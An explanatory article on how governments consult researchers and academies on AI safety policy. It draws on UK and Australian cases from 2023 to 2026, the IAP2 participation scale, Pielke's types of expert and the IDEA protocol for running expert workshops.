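# How governments consult researchers and academies on AI safety policy

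## What it means to consult researchers on AI safety policy

AI safety policy covers the laws, standards and public programmes governments use to try to prevent harm from artificial intelligence. The officials who write it need to know what current systems can do, how they fail and whether the available safeguards work. Ministries employ some people who know this, but many more work in universities, learned societies, research institutes and the companies that build the systems. Governments consult these experts before deciding on policy.

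The British Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, had to consult researchers quickly in late November 2026. On 29 November, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, who direct the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a state body whose researchers test advanced AI models, wrote to him about the growing risks. His office published the letter the next day as *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). Burnham read part of it to a parliamentary committee. In that passage, which The Straits Times quoted in *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, the directors said they believed, "though remain highly uncertain", that AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them. That same weekend, Burnham also questioned Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, and Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, according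 to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*.

His advisers on the question included the heads of two companies with a lot to gain or lose from the answer. Aaronson and Moreno (2025) compared AI consultations in the United States, Colombia and Australia in *Lost in Translation*, and observed that officials tend to rely on academics and business leaders who have developed AI or invested in it. Some of these interests are hard for outsiders to see because people change jobs. Matt Clifford, once the Prime Minister's AI adviser and now chair of the British research funding agency ARIA, took a lobbying role at Anthropic in 2026 and planned to remain ARIA's chair. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, told the government in the letter *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026) that this created "a clear conflict of interest".

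Experts also differ in their access to AI systems. When a Commons committee opened an inquiry in October 2026, it heard first from former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, then from current staff of four AI companies, and then from AISI and senior officials (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026). Former employees can describe a company's safety culture but no longer see its newest model, while current staff see the model but answer to an employer. A university researcher may have neither kind of access and still know more than any of them about, for example, how biologists would misuse a tool.

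### The mechanisms

Governments reach these people in several ways, and the names vary from country to country.

An invited workshop is a meeting or roundtable where participants chosen by the government or a partner body discuss set questions. In October 2023 the Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences, and the UK science ministry held an invitation-only workshop, *Science x AI Safety* (2023), to look for AI risks across the scientific disciplines. A learned society, or academy, such as the Royal Society is a self-governing body of elected or qualified scholars that may advise government but is not part of it. A commissioned academy report is a written assessment that a government requests from one or more academies. Australia's government obtained one on generative AI in early 2023 through the Australian Council of Learned Academies.

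In an expert drafting group, appointed outside experts write a policy text or report, often revising it after comments. Silicon Republic's *‘The stakes are high’* (2025) describes how almost 100 experts wrote the International AI Safety Report of January 2025 this way. A standing panel also consists of appointed outsiders, but they advise repeatedly over a fixed term. Australia's temporary expert group on AI guardrails, which worked until 30 September 2024, was a short-lived example. A government AI institute, such as AISI, employs its own researchers to test AI systems and advise ministers.

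The remaining mechanisms are open to anyone. An open call for evidence is a published invitation to submit written information by a deadline, usually before the government has fixed its proposals. Britain's National Physical Laboratory, the national measurement institute, ran one on AI testing that closed on 9 October 2026. It asked which testing problems its new Centre for AI Measurement should take on first (Crick, 2026, *Have your say on AI testing and assurance in the UK*). US federal agencies issue such calls as requests for information (RFIs) in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. In February 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) issued one, called a "request for comment", about AI models whose weights (the numbers that make a trained model work) anyone can download. In a formal consultation, the government asks for views on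 its specific proposals and normally responds in writing. Colombia's science ministry held one on its draft AI roadmap from 29 January to 6 February 2024.

People confuse calls for evidence with formal consultations, which can create legal problems for British government departments. The government's publishing guidance, *Calls for evidence*, warns of possible "legal consequences" if a department labels a consultation as a call for evidence. The courts hold consultations to stricter rules, and a department cannot escape those rules by changing the label. The Consultation Institute's *Calls for evidence*, from a British body that advises public authorities, cites a 2009 case, *Breckland*, to show that a court may treat a process as a consultation if it was substantially similar to one. The institute also finds that departments use the two terms more or less interchangeably, and suspects that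 the word "evidence" deters people who have something useful to say but don't consider themselves experts. A researcher can better decide how to respond by checking whether the document contains a proposal than by relying on its title. Comments on a proposal's wording are useful, but a department that hasn't made a proposal probably still needs help describing the problem.

### When governments ask

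Researchers can advise a government while it is identifying a risk, comparing options, drafting a text or reviewing a policy already in force. In practice, governments skip some of these stages and return to others.

At the start, researchers can report what they have measured, say how likely a harm is and point to dangers that officials have not thought of. For example, delegates at a 2023 Royal Society workshop, including the Secretary of State, Michelle Donelan, identified near-term risks and discussed how likely they were. The results fed into the international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park a week later, according to the Royal Society (2023).

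When a government is comparing policy options, researchers can estimate what each would achieve, what it would cost and whom it would burden. The NTIA, for example, asked what would follow from leaving model weights open or restricting them. It posed 9 major questions and 52 sub-questions, and most respondents answered only a few. Researchers seem to compare options less often than they describe risks. According to Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level*, a summary of a conference session, two speakers saw a missing layer of "policy options" between the science and the legislation. One of them was Yoshua Bengio, who led the work on the international report.

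Once a draft exists, specialists can test whether its definitions and thresholds cover the systems they should and whether anyone can measure what it requires. American law requires agencies to publish a proposed rule, invite comments and consider them before issuing the final version. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) reviews the research on how much this achieves. In a survey of 115 former officials of the Environmental Protection Agency, respondents valued comments that contained data and technical recommendations. But an analysis of 854 federal rules found that the binding text did not change in roughly two-thirds of the cases where an agency cited a comment. The main choices are often settled before a draft is public, which is a reason for researchers to speak earlier.

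In a review, researchers can help check whether a policy still fits the facts by comparing it with the incidents and test results that have accumulated since its adoption. A parliamentary committee can ask for that comparison more freely than the ministry that wrote the policy. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which the committee published in November after the hearings described above, judged that the most capable models were advancing faster than the ability to manage their risks. It listed the lack of any statutory power to obtain access to models among the gaps in British safeguards.

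### Researchers and citizens

A government consults researchers to find out what is true, or how uncertain it is, whereas it consults citizens to learn what they want and will tolerate, and to give its decisions more legitimacy. The Commons committee made the same distinction. The Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* reports that the committee wants ministers to decide what risks society should accept, with AISI supplying technical evidence for the decision.

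Consulting for evidence and consulting for legitimacy need different standards of success. When a ministry wants evidence, one submission with a sound experiment can be more useful than five hundred without one, even if its author is unrepresentative. When it wants legitimacy, who is missing matters a great deal. Colombia's ministry called its 2024 exercise a citizen consultation, yet Aaronson and Moreno count only 73 participants, 57.5% of them from academia. The exercise failed as a survey of citizens, though it may have worked as a small, hurried expert review.

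The distinction between consulting researchers for their knowledge and consulting citizens for their values is not absolute, because each group has some of both. For example, Australia's Robodebt scheme used automated methods to claim back welfare payments unlawfully, and the people who received its demands knew things about the system that its designers did not.

For public participation, practitioners commonly use a five-level scale from the International Association for Public Participation (IAP2), which attaches a promise to each level (IAP2, 2014). The right-hand column below extends the scale to researchers, although IAP2 did not design it for them.

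| Level | What the government promises | Nearest equivalent with researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Inform | To keep people informed | A published risk assessment, with no request for comment |
| Consult | To listen, acknowledge concerns and explain how the input affected the decision | An open call, an RFI or a formal consultation |
| Involve | To work with people throughout, so that the options reflect their concerns | Workshops at several points, from first scoping to draft |
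| Collaborate | To form solutions together and adopt the advice as far as possible | An expert drafting group |
| Empower | To carry out what they decide | A panel whose safety threshold binds the minister |

The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Spectrum of engagement*, a guide for the agency's staff, explains the practical limits of different levels of engagement. Informing people gives them no part in the decision. Consulting is the "basic minimum", in which the agency asks for views at set points, without dialogue. Empowering is seldom possible because agencies generally may not hand over their decisions. A higher level is not automatically better, and IAP2 considers the levels legitimate depending on the goals, time, resources and degree of concern.

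Even the modest promise a government makes at the "consult" step includes publishing what it received, what it accepted or rejected, and why. Many governments that say they consult do not keep this promise. Aaronson and Moreno added two steps after "consult", called "acknowledge" and "responsive", and concluded that all three countries they studied acknowledged comments but none was responsive. Australia came closest, publishing an account of what it had heard and how this led to the expert group.

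The scale has a weakness when the advisers are experts, because it ranks what the government promises, which may differ from how much influence the advisers have. AISI's directors had no share in Burnham's decision, but their letter was central to what he told Parliament.

### Advocates and brokers

The American political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. describes four ideal types of expert in *Making sense of science in policy and politics*. The pure scientist does research and stays out of the decision. The science arbiter answers a decision-maker's factual questions. The issue advocate tries to reduce the available choices, often to one. The honest broker tries to clarify the choices or add to them, and leaves the decision to others. A review in American Scientist retells his example of a visitor looking for somewhere to eat. The advocate steers the visitor to a favourite restaurant, while the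 broker provides information on all the restaurants.

Pielke considers advocacy fundamental to a healthy democracy, and grants that brokers are sometimes unnecessary, for instance when rival advocates together cover all the options. He objects to the stealth advocate, who presents a preference as if it were a finding. He also doubts that any one person can be an arbiter or a broker on a contested subject, because everyone has biases and gaps in their knowledge, so he would give both jobs to committees. This is an argument for consulting academies and drafting groups rather than individual advisers, provided that the committee includes people who disagree.

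The types are harder to apply to real advice. Tran and colleagues tried it on 2,664 comments that organisations and individuals sent to American agencies about AI. Civil society groups cited research, law, government documents and websites at two to three times the rate of businesses, so the researchers treat them as honest brokers and businesses as issue advocates. This seems too generous to civil society groups. A campaigning organisation can cite widely in support of a single proposal, and the researchers acknowledge that their data do not record which options a comment endorses. A simpler test is to check whether a submission fairly describes at least one policy that its author opposes, which an official can do while reading it.

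### Why AI safety is awkward to consult on

Evidence about AI dates quickly. AISI's directors wrote that the prospect of AI systems improving themselves without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months". Australia's 2023 consultation opened on 1 June, and the government published its interim response seven and a half months later, on 17 January 2024. Advice gathered at that pace can describe models that developers have already replaced. Researchers cope by citing preprints, which are papers released before peer review. Preprints made up 41.9% of the research citations that Tran and colleagues found. Of the distinct preprints, 43.5% had since passed peer review, and that share should rise as the newer ones age. Waiting for reviewed work means reading about older systems, so officials who want current evidence need somebody competent to judge unreviewed papers.

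Companies also own much of the evidence. AISI tests models before release under voluntary agreements, and The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* shows how far it can rely on them. In September 2026 the institute disclosed that, according to Anthropic, nobody outside the United States had access to its Mythos 5.1 model. In October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that testing of the latest generation was under way, but conceded that a country relying on someone else's technology must be realistic about how permanent such access is.

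This kind of dependence makes capture more likely, in which policy comes to serve the regulated companies because they control access, information or the framing of the question. Tran and colleagues find little support for the idea that public comments alone produce capture, since companies cited less evidence than universities or civil society groups did. This finding offers limited reassurance because the study counts citations, while a company's advantage lies largely in its unpublished results. Companies can also reach officials through lobbying, legislative testimony and the press.

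Researchers also disagree about which risks matter. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%. LBC's *PM acknowledges AI 'risks'* reports this alongside a letter from Darren Jones, a former minister, who described a debate ranging from warnings about the end of humanity to claims of "marketing hype". The delegates at the Royal Society in 2023 had concentrated on near-term risks. Tran and colleagues note that no single body can form an expert consensus on AI, so a ministry's choice of whom to ask partly determines which dangers it hears about. Officials can reduce this problem by asking advisers how sure they are (AISI's directors volunteered this) and which competent colleagues would disagree with them.

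## Choosing and combining the mechanisms

An official who needs researchers' advice can follow four steps to decide how to get it. Choosing the mechanism comes last because it depends on the first three steps.

1. State the decision and its date. "The minister will decide by 30 June whether developers must let outsiders test frontier models before release" is precise enough to plan around. (Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.) Counting back from the date shows how long officials can listen and still have time to read the answers.
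2. Name the missing knowledge. For that decision, the ministry may not know whether current tests can detect a dangerous ability, what they would cost a small developer, or whether an existing law already allows inspections.
3. Decide who holds it. The test results may sit with a few companies and government institutes, the costs with developers and auditors, and the legal answer with a handful of law professors. If nobody has the knowledge, consulting will only produce guesses, and the ministry should pay for an experiment.
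4. Pick the mechanism that reaches those people before the date.

Officials who already know whom they need can invite them to a workshop, which is usually the quickest option. If they don't, an open call is better, because people they have never heard of can answer it. An academy suits a question whose evidence is mostly published but scattered across disciplines. A drafting group suits a problem of wording, and a formal consultation then lets outsiders look for faults in the draft. A company is unlikely to answer a public call with what it knows about an unreleased model, so the government needs an institute with access to the model. A question that comes back every few months justifies a standing panel or permanent staff.

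The third step should also cover the ministry's own staff, because somebody has to judge the answers. A department with one AI researcher can collect hundreds of submissions and still struggle to tell whether a confident one is sound. The chair of the UK AI Safety Institute, as AISI was then called, recalled that the British science department employed one AI researcher in June 2023. The institute hired more than 30 technical researchers within about a year.

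The wording of the question matters as much as the choice of people. In June 2023 Australia's industry department asked whether the country had the right governance arrangements for AI. According to the Australian Government's *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia Consultation, Interim Response* (2024), the replies covered medical imaging, deepfakes, copyright and frontier models, and many raised national security, which the department had left out of scope. In September 2024 the department asked instead about a proposed definition of high-risk AI and ten proposed rules. The Productivity Commission, the government's economic advisory body, could then limit its submission, *Regulating AI in high-risk settings* (2024), to the definition and the legal options. A broad question is still right when officials don't yet know what they are missing, but it gives them more to read and less they can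 use directly.

### Speed, breadth and expertise

Speed is how quickly a request produces usable advice, breadth is the number and variety of people heard, and expertise is the relevant knowledge and evidence in what they say. Increasing one often reduces another. A ministry in a hurry turns to people it already knows, because people outside that circle need time to find out that a call exists and organisations need time to agree on a text. The people it knows may be excellent, but they are fewer and more alike. Breadth makes expertise harder to find, because most people who answer a public call are not specialists and officials have to read every response to identify those who are.

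| Case | Time to respond | From close to published output | Number heard | Share from research bodies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colombia, draft AI roadmap, 2024 | 9 days | Less than a month | 73 | 57.5% |
| United States, open model weights, 2024 | 37 days | About 4 months | 326 | 7.7% |
| Canada, AI strategy sprint, 2025 | 31 days | About 3 months | More than 11,000 | – |
| Australia, discussion paper, 2023 | 65 days | 166 days | 510 submissions, 549 attendances at events | 14.8% of published submissions |
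| United Kingdom, Royal Society workshop, 2023 | One meeting | In time for a summit a week later | Invited delegates | Set by the invitation list |
| Australia, academies' report, 2023 | No public window | At most 3 months from the request | 4 lead authors and other contributors | All 4 lead authors |

The Colombian and American counts come from Aaronson and Moreno, and the Australian total comes from the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Published responses*. The department says it published 448 of the 510 submissions, but the page lists 447. Aaronson and Moreno give different figures in their table and prose for several Australian groups. For example, business associations make up 6.7% of respondents in one and 14.3% in the other. The figure for universities, research institutes and think tanks is 14.8% in both.

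These shares are rough. Aaronson and Moreno classify 36% of the published Australian submissions as coming from individuals, while the government counted about 20% of all submissions as written in a personal capacity. The unpublished private submissions are too few to explain the gap, so Aaronson and Moreno must have sorted people differently from the government. A professor who writes without her university's letterhead can easily end up among the individuals, which would make the research share look too small.

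Academics still responded to Colombia's nine-day consultation, but only three respondents came from civil society organisations. A short window seems to reduce the range of respondents more than their expertise, at least when academics are the people already following the ministry's work.

Broad consultations still attracted research bodies, even where these made up a small share of submissions. Australia heard from 66 research bodies and the United States from 25, in each case among hundreds of other submissions. An official looking for expertise loses nothing when more people write in, provided that someone has time to sort the submissions. A longer window doesn't necessarily bring in more responses. Canada's was less than half as long as Australia's but drew many times more people.

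Governments can sometimes get expert advice quickly when researchers have studied the subject beforehand. Australia's academies could produce a report in weeks because their fellows had already spent years on the subject. An institute with its own staff has the same advantage. Governments can also hear a wider range of views without lengthening the consultation if they hold meetings while a call for written submissions is open, as Australia did.

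Much of the delay in a public consultation comes after submissions close. Australia accepted submissions for 65 days and then took another 166 to publish an interim response. Halving the submission period would have saved only about a month, so a ministry that wants to move faster should first look at how it reviews submissions and decides on a response.

### Advice that ages

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found in 2026 that the median time between changes of lead on its capabilities index, which combines results from many tests into one score, was about seven weeks. The consultation windows in Colombia, the United States and Canada all fit within seven weeks, but Australia's was longer. At that rate, the lead could change four or five times between the opening of Australia's call and the interim response.

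This comparison is only a guide, because some models stayed ahead for much longer than the median, and a new leader may be only slightly better than the old one. Some advice also outlasts many models. For example, a legal scholar's view on who should pay when an AI system injures a patient may hold for years.

The Australian Government (2026) ran into this problem when it answered a Senate committee's report on AI adoption. It relied on an official study of employment, which found that AI was not displacing workers on a large scale and that the biggest effects were at least a decade away. The finding may still be right, but the study was based on the capabilities of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, about three years before the government tabled its answer in April 2026.

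A ministry can order its questions by how quickly the answers will go out of date. It can ask about liability, inspection powers and public concerns early and widely, since those answers will stay valid longer. It should wait until as close to the decision as possible to ask what current models can do, and ask people who can reply in days. It can also draft rules that do not depend on today's models. Some Australian respondents recommended "technology neutral" law for this reason.

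### Australia's sequence, 2023 to 2024

Australia used most of the mechanisms one after another, in an order that seems sensible in principle. It began consulting on AI regulation in March 2022, according to a briefing for ministers that the Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026) released with most of the text removed.

The government's National Science and Technology Council commissioned the academies' rapid report on generative AI, and three academies contributed through their joint council, ACOLA. The report appeared in March 2023 and informed the discussion paper that the industry department published on 1 June, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2023). Because the academies reported first, officials had an independent account of the technology before they wrote the discussion paper's questions.

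Anyone could send a written submission until 4 August. Aaronson and Moreno report, from the department's figures, that 64 people attended three roundtables with the minister, 59 attended four other roundtables in person and 81 joined four online. Another 345 took part in a virtual town hall. The department never released the participants' names, so outsiders can read nearly nine-tenths of the written submissions but cannot tell which companies or researchers spoke to the minister. This is a weakness if the worry is capture, because a private meeting with the minister may influence policy more than a written submission.

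Almost all respondents wanted the government to do more about the harms of AI. They broadly agreed that voluntary commitments by companies were not enough for systems that could cause harm. Industry groups preferred to strengthen existing laws through amendments or guidance, while consumer and academic groups were more likely to want new laws or a dedicated AI Act.

They also agreed that rules should be stricter where the risk is higher, but raised objections that a ministry would need to answer before writing them. Some doubted that anyone could predict the risks of a general-purpose frontier model, since those risks depend on how people use it. Others expected companies that assess themselves to underestimate their risks. Respondents could not agree on what "high-risk" meant, and the government listed the definition as further work.

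In its interim response of 17 January 2024, the government accepted much of the diagnosis. It wrote that existing laws "likely do not adequately prevent AI-facilitated harms before they occur", and promised to consider mandatory safeguards for high-risk uses. It based a diagram of the harms at each stage of an AI system's life on a submission from the ARC Centre of Excellence for Automated Decision-Making and Society, a university research centre. In the centre's *ADM+S research cited in Australian Government’s Interim Response to Safe and Responsible*, Campbell (2024) noted that the response also cited the academies' report. In *Australian Government’s interim AI response a sensible first step*, the Australian Academy of Science welcomed the use of the research sector's advice.

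The promise was weaker than it looked. The government said in one passage that its immediate focus was on "what" mandatory safeguards were appropriate, and in another on "whether" they were appropriate. It named no date for deciding. Officials therefore lacked the first thing the procedure calls for, and all the later advice from researchers on mandatory rules concerned a decision that the government could postpone.

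Respondents had also asked for a permanent body of expert advisers. The government said it might consider one in future, and in the meantime it set up a temporary expert group. The group first met on 2 February, 16 days after the interim response. Its job was to advise the industry department on testing, transparency and accountability, including options for guardrails (the government's term for safety rules).

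The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *New artificial intelligence expert group* (2024) lists the group's twelve members. Eight were professors, two of them from the research centre whose submission the government had cited. The others included a barrister, a specialist in Indigenous intellectual property and the head of an institute for responsible AI. None of the published descriptions mentions a company that builds frontier models. Such a group can give legal and technical advice with few obvious conflicts of interest, but it has little direct knowledge of what happens inside those companies.

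The minister, Ed Husic, said the members had the right skills "to steer the formation of mandatory guardrails". The department gave the group until 30 June and later extended its work to the end of September.

On 5 September 2024, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources published its proposals for mandatory guardrails. They followed the 2023 submissions and the expert group's recommendations, according to Chambers' *Australian Government takes the next step to legislate AI in Australia* (2024). The department proposed a definition of high-risk AI, ten guardrails for the people who develop and deploy it, and several legal routes for making the guardrails compulsory. These proposals turned the researchers' general concerns into rules that a parliament could have enacted. The formal consultation closed on 4 October, after 30 days, and drew over 300 submissions.

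### The reversal

The Australian Government did not enact the mandatory guardrails. It released its *National AI Plan* on 2 December 2025, 14 months after the consultation closed, and chose to rely on existing laws and to create an AI Safety Institute. The law firm Maddocks reported that the guardrails would not proceed.

The government also dropped the permanent advisory body, which it had announced in the 2024 budget, as part of a A$21.6 million package, to provide independent advice from civil society, industry and academia. Information Age's *Govt spent $200k on AI group before axing it* describes what happened, using documents that the Senate forced the government to release. The department had 275 applicants and by February 2025 had chosen 12, who sent in their paperwork and heard nothing for six months. In August an official asked the new minister's office for permission to tell all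 the applicants that the body would not go ahead. A policy adviser approved telling the 12 but not the others. The department had spent 15 months and A$188,337 on the selection.

The temporary group had started work in just over two weeks, so finding qualified people can't have been the main obstacle. Permanent appointments need more checks, and the department paid for due diligence and independent advice on the fairness of the process. But a slow selection also gives a government time to change its mind, and in this case Tim Ayres also replaced Husic as minister in May 2025.

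The Senate committee on AI waited longest for a reply. It delivered its final report in November 2024, and the government tabled its response, dated March 2026, on 1 April. The response groups the 13 recommendations by theme instead of answering them one at a time. In the part on safety and regulation, the government lists the numbers of the recommendations it is addressing and describes its existing work, but does not say which ones it accepts or rejects.

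### Which advice survived

The government acted most on advice that required no new obligations. In 2023, businesses complained that they could not work out how to use the many principles and frameworks for responsible AI, and wanted practical help. The government published its *Guidance for AI Adoption* in October 2025, with templates that small firms can edit. Respondents had also asked for labels on AI-generated material, and in December 2025 the government issued a labelling guide for businesses.

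The government also kept following the advice to fix existing laws. The submissions had identified at least ten legal frameworks that might need updating or clarifying. By 2026 the government had amended the criminal code to cover sexual material created or altered with AI, passed a first set of privacy reforms and promised an online duty of care for technology companies. Industry groups had preferred this approach in 2023, and other respondents also supported it, often alongside new legislation.

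The government adopted the testing proposal in a weaker form. Respondents had proposed testing AI systems before release and continuing to audit them afterwards, and the government had considered requiring this. The new institute will monitor and test frontier models, with A$29.8 million over four years. It "will not be a regulator", and the government says it will help ministers, agencies and regulators. Its staff will be able to tell a minister that a model is dangerous, but Australia did not adopt the rules that would have obliged developers to act on such a finding.

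The institute also replaced the advisory body. This made some sense, because full-time staff can run tests and report quickly, which a part-time panel cannot. But the panel's members would have come from outside government and could have disagreed with ministers without much risk to their careers, while the institute's staff work for the government they advise.

Compulsory guardrails, a dedicated AI law and the permanent outside panel were all dropped. Academic and consumer groups had pressed hardest for new law.

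### The reasons given

The government gave its reasons for dropping the panel mostly in private. In its talking points, it told officials to mention "the rapidly evolving landscape of AI", to say that it was prudent to consider how best to obtain expert advice, and to explain the 15 months by pointing to a "rigorous and comprehensive process". A spokesperson later called the new approach "more dynamic and responsive". The pace of AI is a fair reason to want full-time staff, but a poor explanation for leaving 12 chosen experts without news for six months.

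The government noted on the consultation page that feedback on the proposed guardrails had partly shaped the National AI Plan, as IAPP's *Australia unveils AI policy roadmap* reported. Respondents therefore know that somebody read their submissions, but not which arguments changed the policy. In its 2026 response, the government called the existing legal frameworks "robust" and made them the foundation of its approach. It did not explain why it had changed its January 2024 view that existing laws probably failed to prevent harm in advance.

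Australia's Productivity Commission, which had taken part in the guardrails consultation, separately advised the government in 2025 to pause work on the guardrails and to use new AI laws only as a "last resort". It estimated that AI could add A$116 billion to the economy over a decade. Information Age says the government's shift followed this advice. An expert body may therefore have helped undo what other experts had recommended, because the question had changed from how to prevent harm to how to avoid losing growth.

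The evidence doesn't establish industry capture, though the outcome might suggest it because it is close to what industry groups asked for in 2023. The commission is not a company, ministers had changed, and governments elsewhere were also retreating from regulation. The attendance lists for the minister's roundtables are missing, which makes capture harder to confirm or rule out.

Some researchers who had taken part were angry. Toby Walsh, a member of the temporary expert group, warned in early 2026 that without guardrails young Australians risked being "sacrificed for the profits of big tech". In *Australia's official plan for AI safety isn't much more than a single dot point*, Bello y Villarino and Fraser (2026) asked whether the plan would be enough. Academics quoted by Scimex, an Australian service that collects scientists' reactions to the news, pointed out that safety came only at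 actions 7, 8 and 9 of the plan. They accepted that overly restrictive rules could slow the country down, but feared the government was telling global technology companies that profit could come before safety.

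## Running an invited workshop

A workshop's main advantage over written submissions is that experts can question one another while officials listen. Its main weakness is that the organisers choose who attends and usually write the only account of what happened. Careful preparation can let outsiders judge how much this weakness mattered, but it can't remove it.

### Preparing the meeting

Officials start by choosing a question that participants can answer in the time available. "What are the risks of AI?" will produce a long list, while a specific question such as "Which of our six planned tests could a frontier model recognise as a test?" may produce an answer the ministry can use right away. Broad questions still suit horizon scanning, which is meant to spot dangers early. The Royal Society asked a broad question at its workshop before the 2023 AI Safety Summit, and also planned to use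 the answers in its own report, *Science in the Age of AI*.

Organisers can choose guests by listing the disciplines the question touches and the main positions in the dispute, then finding at least two people for each, so that nobody has to represent a whole side. *Mathematically aggregating experts’ predictions of possible futures* explains that forecasting researchers recommend mixed groups because members bring different perspectives and cross-examine each other's reasoning. Self-assurance is a poor reason to invite someone, because more confident people are no more accurate on average, according to *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups*.

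It also helps to settle each participant's role. *Co‐designing and building an expert‐elicited non‐parametric Bayesian network model*, a study of how an oyster parasite spreads, distinguishes the decision-maker who needs the answer, the facilitator who manages the discussion and the experts who supply the judgements. One person can fill two roles if the organisers make this clear and limit the effect of any personal motives. In AI safety the roles frequently overlap, because the people who know a model best often work for its developer.

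Academics may be slower to criticise a policy in front of the minister responsible for it and the head of their main funder, so organisers might collect views in writing before such guests speak. In *AI Safety Summit Diary* (2023), Gina Neff, a professor who studies technology and democracy, describes sharing a table at the Royal Society workshop with AI minister Viscount Camrose, the chief executive of the national research funding body, a Cambridge professor and the Society's head of policy.

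Participants need time to read the evidence before the workshop. A few pages on what researchers know, what they dispute and what the terms mean will save the first hour of the meeting. Before the summit, the UK government (2023) produced a good paper of this kind on the capabilities and risks of frontier AI, reviewed by outside experts with quite different outlooks. But it published the paper on 25 October, after three of its four main partner workshops.

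The organisers should also tell people, before they accept, whether their names and remarks will become public. Many British meetings use the Chatham House Rule, under which participants may repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. Company employees and civil servants probably speak more freely under this rule, but readers of the resulting note can't tell whose interests a remark reflects. A reasonable compromise is to publish the list of participants without attributing remarks to them.

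### Private estimates before open discussion

Open discussion distorts judgement in predictable ways. People drift towards the first number they hear (anchoring), defer to the most senior or talkative person (dominance) and are too sure of their own answers (overconfidence). The Delphi method counters the first two by collecting anonymous estimates in several rounds and showing everyone the group's answers between rounds. The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) is a modified Delphi that adds a full discussion.

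Suppose a ministry wants to know how likely skilled testers are, given 40 hours, to get a particular model to provide weapons advice that its safeguards should block. Five experts each study the evidence alone and write down their lowest and highest plausible probabilities and a best estimate. The facilitator shows all the estimates without names and asks for the reasons behind them, especially the extreme ones. The experts then estimate again in private, and an analyst averages the results. The figures below are invented.

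| Expert | First round: lowest / best / highest | Second round: lowest / best / highest |
|---|---|---|
| Security researcher | 60 / 80 / 90% | 60 / 75 / 90% |
| Company tester | 5 / 15 / 30% | 30 / 45 / 65% |
| Biosecurity specialist | 20 / 50 / 80% | 40 / 60 / 80% |
| Legal scholar | 20 / 40 / 70% | 40 / 60 / 80% |
| Machine-learning academic | 50 / 65 / 80% | 50 / 60 / 75% |
| Average | 31 / 50 / 70% | 44 / 60 / 78% |

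During the discussion, the company tester learns that the ministry meant testers with direct technical access, not people typing into the public chat service as she had imagined, and she raises her estimate. She also mentions that the developer has added a second filter since the security researcher last broke in, and he lowers his estimate a little. The average best estimate rises from 50% to 60%, and the gap between the highest and lowest best estimates shrinks from 65 points to 30.

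Without the private first round, the security researcher might have opened with "80%" and drawn the others' estimates towards it. Or the group might have argued about the model for an hour without noticing that two members were answering different questions. Because the analyst combines the estimates mathematically, nobody has to press the company tester to agree with the rest. The ministry should receive the 60% estimate, the remaining range of 45% to 75%, and the reasons for that range.

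The answer can still be wrong when the range narrows, because five people who have read the same paper can share its mistake. The best evidence for the protocol comes from predictions that were later checked. *Reimagining peer review as an expert elicitation process* cites accurate forecasts of which research findings other scientists could replicate, although its authors helped develop the protocol. Forecasts of rare catastrophes can't be checked in the same way, so the method is safest for questions that testers can settle within months, like the one in the example.

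Running a workshop also takes effort, though less than one might expect. For *The bii4africa dataset of faunal and floral population intactness estimates*, a study of how land use affects African wildlife, the organisers held a one-hour online meeting, then emailed a recording, written instructions and a spreadsheet. A full response required 54 estimates from a primate expert and 297 from a plant expert, but experts could skip questions they knew too little about. In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018) suspected that conservation managers keep to informal methods because they have seen too few examples that fit their deadlines and budgets. Officials working on AI may keep to informal methods for the same reason.

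### Writing the note

Someone other than the facilitator should take notes. For each disputed point, the note-taker records what each side believes, roughly how many people hold each view, and what evidence would change their minds. A phrase like "some participants felt" is of little use to a minister, who can't tell how many people it refers to or who they are. Participants then check the draft for errors, ideally within a few days, so that the note arrives before the decision is made.

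On 23 February 2022, the British Academy, Britain's academy for the humanities and social sciences, held an online roundtable between its experts and the government's Office for AI (British Academy, 2022). The timing was right because the Office was still preparing a White Paper (a statement of proposed policy) on AI regulation, so officials could change the text after hearing the advice.

### Britain's programme before the 2023 summit

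The British government organised many meetings before the first global summit on AI safety, held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The introduction in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists four official partner events. The Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, discussed British strengths in AI safety on 11 October. The British Academy discussed AI for the public good on 12 October, and the trade association techUK discussed risks and solutions in the technology sector on 17 October. The Royal Society held its event on 25 October.

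The science department and others added more events to meet demand, including roundtables with chief executives, venture capital firms and think tanks. There were 24 events in total, most of them attended by ministers, and hundreds of people took part. Officials summarised the results on another page of the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), dated 31 October.

In that summary, participants broadly agreed with the frontier risks the government had chosen for the summit but added others, such as deepfakes, fraud, biased decisions, job losses and autonomous weapons. Some argued that better data and technology would not be enough, because the harm depends on how people use AI. They wanted social scientists and the public involved. Participants supported the government's preference for regulating outcomes rather than particular technologies, and warned that complicated rules could favour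 large companies, many of them based abroad, over small ones.

The officials acknowledged that a view could appear in their summary because many people held it or because one person had offered a valuable insight. Participants did not have to provide evidence, and the organisers never tested whether a shared position existed. A minister can therefore use the summary as a list of concerns to investigate, but not to judge how common or well founded any of them is. Because the summary merges all 24 events, readers also can't separate what investors wanted from what scientists knew.

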